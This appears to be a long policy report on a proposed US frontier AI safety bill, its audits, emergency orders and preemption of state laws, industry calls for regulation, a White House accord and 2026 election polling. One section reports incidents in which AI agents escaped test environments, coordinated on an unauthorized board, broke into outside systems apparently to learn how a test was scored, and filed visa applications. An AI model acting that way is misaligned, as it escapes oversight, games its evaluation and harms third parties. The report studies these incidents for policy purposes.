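Alder would have no duties even if its model were dangerous and trained on biological data, which is a familiar drawback of compute thresholds.

Birch is the harder case because it has spent $1.5 billion, could plainly afford an auditor, and may have a model as capable as Elm's. It escapes the heavier duties because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. If either were enough, Birch would need a framework and an audit. The sponsors may have wanted to spare start-ups that have nothing to sell yet, but a start-up with $1.5 billion for development is hardly fragile. The same problem arises with the largest developers, since one with $4 billion in revenue and $60 billion in spending would not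 need an IVO.

The spending test would cover Cedar, requiring it to publish a framework and submit to audits, even though its $200 million over three years is far below the $500 million in annual revenue that the state laws and the June draft use. The test also leaves out universities. Because companies would recalculate their totals every month, a fast-growing developer would enter a higher tier within weeks and then have 90 days to comply, instead of waiting for the next calendar year.

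The definition of an affiliate needs correcting. Read literally, it covers only companies linked "through an intermediary," so a parent that owns a laboratory directly might not have to add its own revenue to the laboratory's. A court might well reject that reading, but a committee could remove the doubt with a one-word amendment.

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone. He is nearly right, because the fixed costs that worried critics of licensing would fall on companies that have already spent at least $1 billion. The fines are less carefully scaled, since a developer of any size can be fined up to $1 million a day for violating the reporting rules. A 20-day violation could cost Birch three years of revenue, though a judge could impose much less.

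### Chinese developers of open-weight models

The bill applies to any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," and it counts making a model available for others to copy as deployment. In American law, foreign commerce means commerce between the United States and other countries. A Chinese company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and published its parameters for Americans to download would therefore have to publish a safety report and disclose incidents. If it also met the revenue and spending tests, it would need an auditor. A company that trained its model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold would have no duties under the bill.

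It would be hard to make the company comply if it has no American office, bank account or customers. A company that sells access to its models in the United States would have more to lose, because a court could order it to obey the law and could seize any assets within the court's reach.

The emergency powers would help a little. An order against a model binds its developer and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with the developer. An American cloud company that hosted the model under a contract with the Chinese developer would probably have to stop, but a company that had downloaded the same files on its own probably would not. The order would also cover modified copies of the model, but it would not bind a person who made one unless they were working with the developer.

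A ban on federal use of such models is already before Congress. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the China FIREWALL Act in October with Nick LaLota, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

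The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, so it should have little effect on the American lead over China unless the government issues an emergency order.

### Emergency orders

If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce secretary has emergency power over its development, release and internal use. This power applies to every frontier developer, including Birch.

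The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip that step if the danger were too imminent to wait. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making new findings each time.

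Before a final order, courts could review the restriction only on constitutional grounds. If an order stopped all of Elm's models and all its revenue came from them, 45 days would cost it about $1.6 billion. An official who acted on a mistaken report could therefore do great damage before a judge looked at the evidence. To discourage this, the bill sends every order to Congress within three days and makes the secretary prove the case at the hearing. These protections help, but they are weaker than prompt court review. Congress could let a judge review a provisional order within a week while it stayed in force.

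The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over 45 days for a single continuing violation. That is well below the $1.6 billion Elm would save by ignoring the order. But the criminal penalties make defiance unattractive, since anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also bar everyone else in the executive branch, including the president, from restricting a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except through this procedure. That should reassure developers who fear an improvised order from the White House. The limit would also complicate Lieu's Kill Switch Act, which gives a similar power to the Homeland Security Department. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to specify how the two laws would work together.

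### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation but not lower them. This makes sense for the dollar amounts, because inflation would otherwise pull smaller and smaller companies into the heavier tiers.

The rule is backwards for computation. More efficient training would let dangerous models fall below the threshold, as it would under the state laws, and only a new act of Congress could lower the threshold. The bill tells the Under Secretary to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and to take more efficient training into account, but it does not let the Under Secretary lower the threshold to do so.

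The restriction has a reasonable basis, since a regulator who can lower a threshold can extend the law to companies that Congress meant to leave alone. Small developers raised this objection to California's SB 1047. Congress could guard against this by letting the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold while keeping the revenue and spending tests fixed. Small companies would then have to publish reports on more of their models, but they still would not need auditors.

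### How much risk is acceptable

An IVO would judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model promises benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the IVO valued each life at $10 million, the expected loss would be $1 billion, and the model would pass easily. It would still pass if the chance of the attack were 40 percent, because the expected loss would then be $40 billion. An IVO would probably try to avoid approving such a model, but the definition gives it no way to do so. The definition also requires less protection for a more useful model.

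Regulators have to weigh benefits to some extent, because a standard of zero risk would forbid every frontier model, including one that helped hospitals find and fix security flaws before criminals could use them. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, as Gary Marcus noted when he proposed a similar test in 2023. But patients can refuse a drug, and those who take it receive both the benefit and the risk, whereas the victims of an engineered virus may never have used the model that helped to make it.

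The IVO would also need a forecast of the benefits, and the obvious source would be the developer. A safety engineer who can test whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses may have no idea how much the model will add to the economy. Congress could make the judgment easier by setting a maximum probability of mass death that applies regardless of the benefits. Choosing the number would be unpleasant, but if Congress didn't, each IVO would choose its own.

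### Finding enough inspectors

To get a license, an IVO would have to describe its tests and methods, show that its staff are qualified and prove that it is independent of the AI industry. The last two conditions are hard to meet together, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

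The sponsors seem to have expected a shortage of IVOs. IVOs could hire specialist subcontractors, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that has room for a client. If no organization qualifies, the duty would never begin, and Elm would have nothing beyond Cedar's yearly audit.

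A licensed IVO would have very few clients. If it had five of equal size, each would supply 20 percent of its income, and losing one could force it to lay off staff. Developers would choose their own IVOs, so a strict IVO might lose business to a lenient one. To address this, the bill relies mostly on the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules. Having the government assign IVOs to developers would be a stronger remedy. Keith reports that Utah legislators are already worried about companies that select and pay their own auditors.

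The threat of losing its license gives an IVO the opposite incentive. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if a model the IVO verified falls short of the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution. An IVO would therefore be wise to mention every weakness it can think of, which could make the serious ones harder to notice. It would have little to fear from lawsuits, because the bill makes it immune unless someone proves that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

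After a bad report, a developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report, but the bill does not plainly require it to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the strength of the system depends on rules that do not exist yet. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours.

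The bill partly addresses NetChoice's worry about trade secrets. Developers could require yearly auditors to read sensitive material on company premises and bar them from taking notes or copies. They could also impose narrower confidentiality rules on IVOs and redact the published reports. Too much redaction would make the bill less useful for building public confidence, so state and federal officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction in an IVO's report.

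The FRONTIER Act also authorizes no money for the new office it creates, despite giving that office a great deal of work, and the fees it allows cover only the cost of registration. According to Trahan's FAQ, the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared with its present $15 million.

### Gottheimer's alternative: a government review

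Gottheimer, a co-chair of the Democratic commission that rejected the June draft, wants the government to do the testing itself. His American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

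If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This rule addresses the fear that cautious officials will delay an application indefinitely, but it also means that a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency didn't finish its review in time.

The NSA already has cleared staff and secret intelligence about foreign attackers, so Gottheimer's bill doesn't depend on a market for inspectors that may never develop. Its drawbacks are a delay of up to two months before release and less public information, because an intelligence agency cannot easily explain why it approved a model. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump favored a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

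A review before release also comes too late for some dangers. The Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI was still testing, so an NSA review would not yet have begun. The FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to examine how a company uses its models internally as well as what it releases. Congress could combine the two kinds of review, with IVOs watching how the largest companies work and the NSA testing models for the few abilities that require classified knowledge to assess.

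### What the bill does to state laws

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. State attorneys general who opt in could receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal duties. The ban is far narrower than the one in the June draft. California's law on summaries of training data would probably survive, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

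The word "new" makes it unclear whether the clause covers existing state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But all three already exist, and a court could decide that their obligations are not new. It could also decide the opposite, because the text forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, and a ban on enforcement makes most sense if it covers existing ones. Companies and states would probably have to litigate for a year or more to find out. If the sponsors want to displace the three laws, they should name them or delete "new."

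The clause also protects every company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to those above 10^26 operations. Alder would have no federal duty to disclose the dangers of its biological model, and a state that discovered the problem could not impose one. The clause covers reporting of "safety or security incidents" generally, so a state might be unable to require a chatbot's developer to report suicides among its adult users, even though federal law would not require this either. A court could use the clause's headings, which refer to "frontier AI," to narrow it, but Congress could solve the problem more reliably by limiting the preemption to companies that have the matching federal duty.

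The bill would also leave a gap between the end of state powers and the start of federal requirements. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the states would lose their powers that day, because section 9 has no delayed starting date, but large developers would not need a federal framework or audit until 1 March 2028. If the first IVO received its license on that date, Elm could wait until March 2029 to hire one. Ending each state law on the day its federal replacement takes effect would avoid this gap.

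Once in force, the preemption would be permanent, because the bill contains no expiry date. In Keith's account of the December panel, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized "a three-year preemption provision" in the bill and called three years "a lifetime in AI." The only three-year period in the bill is the 36 months over which companies add up their revenue and spending. The three-year limit comes from the June draft, and Fiefia, or Keith in reporting his remarks, probably confused the two. Fiefia's objection is stronger against a permanent ban than a temporary one, although this ban covers fewer subjects than he may have thought.

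The sponsors defended a single standard when they introduced the bill. Trahan said it would give developers "a single, clear national standard," and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork." In an opinion article promoting the June draft, Trahan had proposed turning the strongest state provisions into a federal standard, according to her office. The nation's governors want a fairly similar division of labor. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November they asked Congress to handle risks of national scope and leave states room to govern how people use AI.

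Trahan had already released an outline of a new version on 19 November that would switch to floor preemption, though she has not published the bill text. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their leadership on 18 November, has said he would reject a ceiling and is drafting a testing and auditing bill that would also set a floor.

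A floor would fix several of the bill's weaknesses. If the federal compute threshold became too high, a state could set a lower one. If no IVO qualified, Illinois would still have its audits. But which law protects people more would often depend on the company. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $900 million on AI over three years would have to hire an auditor under Illinois law but not under the federal bill, because its spending is below $1 billion. For Elm, the federal rules would be stricter. Trahan will have to specify in the text whether judges should compare whole laws or individual duties, and for which developers.

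A floor would also take away most of what the industry gets from the bargain, because developers would face federal audits as well as the strictest state's requirements. Obernolte presented the bill in July as a way to give developers "clear rules of the road," and his office promised that it would prevent a patchwork. He has not signed on to the rewrite, according to the Politico report, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She would gain the Democrats who rejected the June draft but lose the bill's leading Republican, who chairs his party's policy committee in the House. The two could still compromise on, for example, a ceiling that applies only where federal duties are already in force and only to the companies that have them.

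## The companies' request for regulation and the White House accord

In September 2026, some of the companies that the FRONTIER Act would regulate most heavily asked for rules. OpenAI wanted Congress to pass a national safety law before the session ended, and the head of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down. By the end of the month, the companies had a voluntary agreement with the White House, but Congress had not passed a law.

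### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

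Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by late September Anthropic had disclosed four similar accidents, in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta had disclosed a testing incident too. OpenAI then revealed that its agents had also probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported.

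Supporters of a federal law could now name a victim, which they had never been able to do when they warned about catastrophes. But the incidents support rules on containment and reporting more directly than rules on weapons, because an agent breaking into a company's computers does not show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What OpenAI and Amodei asked for

OpenAI made its request on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments." He asked for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. Developers would also have to monitor their models for behavior that violates human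 intent. If a model broke into another organization's systems during a test, its developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing.

These duties would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, not to start-ups or researchers. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He did not endorse a particular bill, so a sponsor could not yet claim OpenAI's support for one. He said only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised safety standards.

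The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists among OpenAI's requests a mandatory alignment test before deployment, which would check whether the model behaves as its developer intends. That seems to be a misreading, because Lehane mentioned such a test as one OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before using the model more widely inside the company.

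OpenAI had published a fuller plan in June, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). It proposed building a federal framework on the state frontier laws and making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main institution for frontier safety. According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, the center would evaluate models and recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. Altman's 2023 proposal was much stronger, since the agency he proposed could have revoked a developer's license.

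Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was closer to Altman's old position. In June, he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He wanted frontier models to go through technical tests and audits, as airplanes do, and the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued mainly that the industry must slow down so that companies and governments have time to find and reduce the dangers (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). The news agency ANI listed his three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Satya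 Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google also endorsed the call to slow down.

A developer can obey a law requiring audits whatever its rivals do, but an agreement on the pace of development has to include the rivals. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and does nothing to make its rivals' models safer. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law, even if their motive is safety, so they might need the government's permission or an act of Congress before they could make a firm agreement.

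Lehane asked for help with both, but treated them separately. He wanted Congress to write the safety requirements, while OpenAI would work with other laboratories on industry standards "with or without government support" and argue abroad for common rules on when development should slow or stop.

### The administration's reply

Vice President JD Vance did not separate the two requests when reporters asked him about them on 14 September. According to IANS, he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them," which looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse." He did not name a company or explain what he thought the companies would gain. He also said the United States was in a long-term race with China and had to stay ahead.

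The race with China is a serious objection to Amodei's proposal to slow development, at least until China agrees to something similar. Most of Lehane's list would hardly slow anyone down, so the objection is weak there. Vance did not reject regulation altogether, but he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on any rules so that they would last.

President Trump was more dismissive. According to Sunil, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel." He also claimed that his administration had already stopped people in the industry from doing bad things. But any protection his judgment provides ends with his term, and it depends on his finding out about a dangerous model, which no federal law required the companies to tell him about.

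Vance softened his suspicion of Amodei within two days. He said on the All-In Podcast that everybody he knew considered Amodei "very earnest" and that Amodei's position was "not about regulatory capture," according to The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*. He still thought the companies were asking the wrong people for help. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, and if the danger was already loose, they should build defenses against it.

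That advice works only if a company's rivals are not building the same thing. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks that summer. But a pause at one company does not bind the others, which is the usual reason for having a law.

Vance had a better point about defenses. He complained that companies were desperate for tools to protect themselves from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models and could not get them. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and had just added another 150 organizations. A small hospital outside that group had reason to feel exposed. But wider access would also have helped attackers, because the same model can be used to find security flaws to fix or to exploit.

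In October Vance told NBC News that AI developers should bear the main responsibility for the consequences of their technology. He worried that the companies might gain from excessive regulation because it could shield them from that responsibility, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. He also compared the mood around AI to the panic of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Regulation could shield developers from liability in two ways. A developer sued after an accident could tell the jury that it had passed every federal test, which might persuade them that it had been careful. Congress could also make compliance a complete defense, or bar the lawsuits outright. But one sentence in the law preserving people's right to sue would prevent the second result, and Lehane's post did not ask for protection from lawsuits. The White House's own framework of March 2026, which would stop states from penalizing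 developers for other people's crimes, would protect developers more than anything he requested.

### Whose interests the request served

The best test of the Trojan horse theory is which rules the companies supported and who would have paid for them. Lehane said OpenAI had supported the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. On 9 September he endorsed four more California bills. Two dealt with organizations that assess or audit AI, and one would require gene synthesis companies to screen for biological threats. The fourth would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots used by minors, which could cost OpenAI money.

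These endorsements came only after the legislature had passed all four bills. Lehane wrote that the bills were on their way to Governor Newsom, but Newsom had signed two of them the day before, according to The Next Web. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them in the past and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. That may be true, but endorsing the bills while their passage was still uncertain would have been much better evidence of it.

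OpenAI took more of a risk in August, when it asked California to add new rules to SB 53. Fortune (2026) treated this as a break from the assumption that companies always prefer less regulation, but cited an expert who thought preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive. One of these rules would require companies to notify organizations whose systems a model had broken into. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could expect to be among the first companies to which such a rule applied, so it's hard to see the rule as designed to burden competitors. The wording leaves companies some discretion, since they would owe a notice only if their model had "materially" accessed, altered or destroyed something protected.

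The companies also lobby through trade groups and can spend money on elections. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include OpenAI and Google, backed the June draft that paired federal audits with a broad block on state laws. It then opposed the Chip Security Act. CCIA, which lobbies for Google and Meta, campaigned to override state AI laws. This is consistent with OpenAI's request for federal audits, but it suggests that much of the industry prefers federal duties to come with preemption of state laws.

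Lehane wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted, and he hoped Congress would eventually codify the rules the states had in common, an approach he called "reverse federalism." He added that harmonizing the rules need not prevent them from changing, but he did not say whether states could still set stricter rules once a federal law existed. If they could not, OpenAI would gain a single set of rules in exchange for duties that Illinois law will largely impose on it anyway.

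Lehane's exemption for start-ups might not spare a newer rival the fixed costs that worried critics of licensing in 2023, because a company able to train a frontier model might count as a well-resourced laboratory. He also wanted the rules to depend on capability. A test based on capability would cover a small team that built a highly capable model cheaply, even though a test based on resources would exempt it. Congress would have to decide whether the rules apply to developers that meet either test or only to those that meet both, and that choice would affect which of OpenAI's future competitors are covered.

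Rules for open-weight models are similarly hard to draft. Lehane said that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name," although his company sells access to closed models and would be expected to have the opposite commercial interest. But he also wanted mandatory monitoring, which raises the same difficulty as a compulsory off switch unless the law requires developers to monitor only their own use of their models.

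It is unclear whether financial motives explain the companies' request for regulation. According to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome a settled federal rule, but a company that tells them its industry could lose control of its products also gives them a reason not to buy. Altman's reasons for changing his position are equally unclear. He asked for licensing in 2023, for rules that would not slow the industry in 2025, and for slower frontier development in 2026. He may have been responding to new evidence as models improved, or to changes in OpenAI's interests.

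A company can sincerely ask for regulation that would also benefit it. Amodei could believe every word of his essay and still lead a company that would gain if everyone slowed down while it was near the lead. Vance's doubts about motive were reasonable, but they were not a good reason to refuse a bill, because Congress can write rules that keep lawsuits available, give newcomers time to comply and let states act where federal law does not. If OpenAI opposed such a bill, Vance would have much better evidence for his doubts.

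### The accord of 29 September

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence seventeen days after Amodei published his essay. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The name comes from Trump, who ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." At the event, Vance again preferred working with the companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

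The accord is two pages long. Mascellino describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
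3. An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

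The accord's main advantage is speed. By then the FRONTIER Act had waited more than two months without a hearing, and even if it had become law that day, the large developers it covers would have had a year before their first audit. The accord also applies from training onward, so it covers the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face. It imposes no fee or waiting period on start-ups and does not hold up a release while a Chinese competitor catches up. The board committee could matter more than it sounds, because directors who have received a written warning from an auditor will find it difficult to claim later that they were not told.

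A signatory that ignores the accord faces no fine. The Federal Trade Commission can, however, act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised an audit it never had would be taking a legal risk. A company could still keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor.

The White House accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Nothing in it prevents an evaluator from helping to design a company's controls and then judging them, or from agreeing to examine only the safest part of the system. Desai's firm sells AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter standards, but her criticism is right. Illinois dealt with auditors' financial conflicts in only a few sentences of its law.

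Desai also warned that assessments could become too expensive for smaller firms, which qualifies the claim that the accord creates no barriers. If hospitals and banks begin to expect the kind of audit that OpenAI and Google have, a start-up may have to buy one to win their business, even though no law requires it.

The accord commits only the companies that signed it. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella endorsed Amodei's call, and neither did DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. A statute could apply to Microsoft immediately and would automatically cover the next American company to train a frontier model, whereas the accord covers a newcomer only if it chooses to join. Companies that worry less about safety have less reason to join.

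The accord is also poorly designed to win public trust. Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Yet in Mascellino's description of the four layers, the auditor reports to the board committee, and no layer requires the company to publish the findings. A report they can't read will do little to reassure people who already distrust the companies. Before the signing, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, stressed in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* the need to make sure that the laboratories' decisions serve the public interest.

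### From the signing to December

On 4 October Trump named a task force to deal with the questions the accord left open. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the FTC lead it, and its members include Vance and David Sacks (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government's responsibility should be.

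The task force's first action was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). This went further than one would expect from an administration that preferred self-policing. According to a State Department spokesman, the task force acted because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test.

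A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress to require developers to report incidents. A statute would have defined which incidents count, set a deadline and applied the same penalty to every developer. Since Congress has passed no such law, a company that ignored the task force would mainly risk the president's displeasure. That can be a real threat to a company that wants federal contracts, but how serious it is depends on who is in favor at the White House. Anthropic, whose chief executive Trump had mocked a month before, might reasonably prefer a law enforced by the courts.

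At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts the 120 days for the task force's own report from the adoption of its charter around then, which would make the report due in mid-February instead of at the start of the month.

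The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met representatives of the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting added heft to the agreement.

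Dates make the promises easier to check, because in January anyone can ask a company for the name of its auditor. But the companies have four weeks to hire an auditor and may do so a month before the minimum standards for the controls exist. An auditor hired in December could start by helping to write those standards, which is the conflict of interest that Desai described.

The officials and companies also discussed recent discoveries by AI developers that affect cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." A standing group that can discuss such a problem quickly is useful, though outsiders have to rely on the participants' own assessment of the threat.

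No deadline under the accord had passed by 4 December, so the companies had not yet had to prove they would keep it. The first deadlines fall just before the current Congress ends on 3 January. By the time the task force reports in February, every AI bill that this Congress has not passed will have lapsed.

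## The 2026 election and the new Congress

The Congress that begins on 3 January 2027 will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, after an election in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice. Most Americans had wanted stricter rules since at least 2024, but Congress passed no general AI law. Part of the reason is that people who want regulation have different problems in mind, and a bill on frontier models addresses only one of them.

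### What Americans tell pollsters

In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center early in 2026, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as Hendrix reported. The share was 77 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. A statement like that is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention anything the respondent would have to give up.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Wording alone can't explain so large a gap, but the question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about identity theft would have given the same answer as someone worried about a runaway model.

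In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. Sixty-two percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. At least a fifth of the public must therefore want more regulation but have little confidence that the government will regulate well. Those people have less reason to reward a member of Congress for passing a law, which may help explain why such large majorities have put so little pressure on Congress.

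### Do rules raise trust, and does trust raise use?

People can want a technology regulated without distrusting it. People who fly every week, for example, also want strict aircraft inspections. Supporters of AI rules often argue that rules would lead people to trust AI and so use it more.

The second step looks weak for everyday products. According to Pew, the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in the summer of 2023 to 34 percent in early 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed, from 52 to 50 percent. Trust may matter more to a hospital or a bank, where mistakes have serious consequences and the buyer can wait.

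The first step depends on who enforces the rules. A federal audit will reassure people only if they trust the auditor or the government that licensed it, and Pew's figures suggest that many would not. A law could still earn trust by preventing accidents, but that would take years and help the industry little in the meantime.

Public distrust probably hurts AI companies more when they try to build data centers than when they sell their products. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that, in its exit polls, most voters expect AI to do more harm than good, and those voters oppose having a data center in their community. Voters who expect AI to help society are more open to one. This is only a correlation, and a noisy data center nearby might be what turns a person against AI. But a developer that wants land and electricity has a stronger commercial reason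 to care about public opinion than its sales alone would give it.

### What voters did in November

According to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. These add up to the 56 percent that Crowell & Moring cites, though the law firm describes the question as covering both AI and data centers. If so, we can't tell from the answers which of the two a voter had in mind.

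The question also didn't require voters to rank AI against other issues, and a voter can call several issues a major factor. CBS News found that data centers were not the most important issue. Before the election, a Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centers, but they ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. An investment analyst quoted in the same article thought the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but that is hard to reconcile with the polls.

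The local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters had to decide a specific question. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 measures on restricting data centers in 10 states, more than half of them in Ohio, though other trackers' counts differed slightly. Some measures banned data centers outright, while others limited their energy use or only advised officials to act. Voters went against the industry on 40 of the 41. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of industrial projects. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot in places where people are already angry, so the results overstate how often voters across the country would go against the industry. Still, 76 percent of voters in the NBC poll said they would oppose a new data center in their own community.

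Several Democrats who campaigned against data centers won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after attacking him for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, who had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development," announced a halt to new data center permits as opposition grew. Gina Hinojosa, who told voters that the halt existed "in name only," defeated him.

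Husted had sponsored a bipartisan bill on AI companion chatbots in July, but the campaign over AI in Ohio was mostly about tax breaks and electricity, which a chatbot bill doesn't address. The bill should have helped him if voters had simply wanted their senators to regulate AI.

Political committees on both sides spent heavily to influence candidates. Leading the Future, a network that favors light national rules in place of state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safety rules. These are early pledges and gifts, not campaign totals, but they show how unequal the two sides' funding was at the start.

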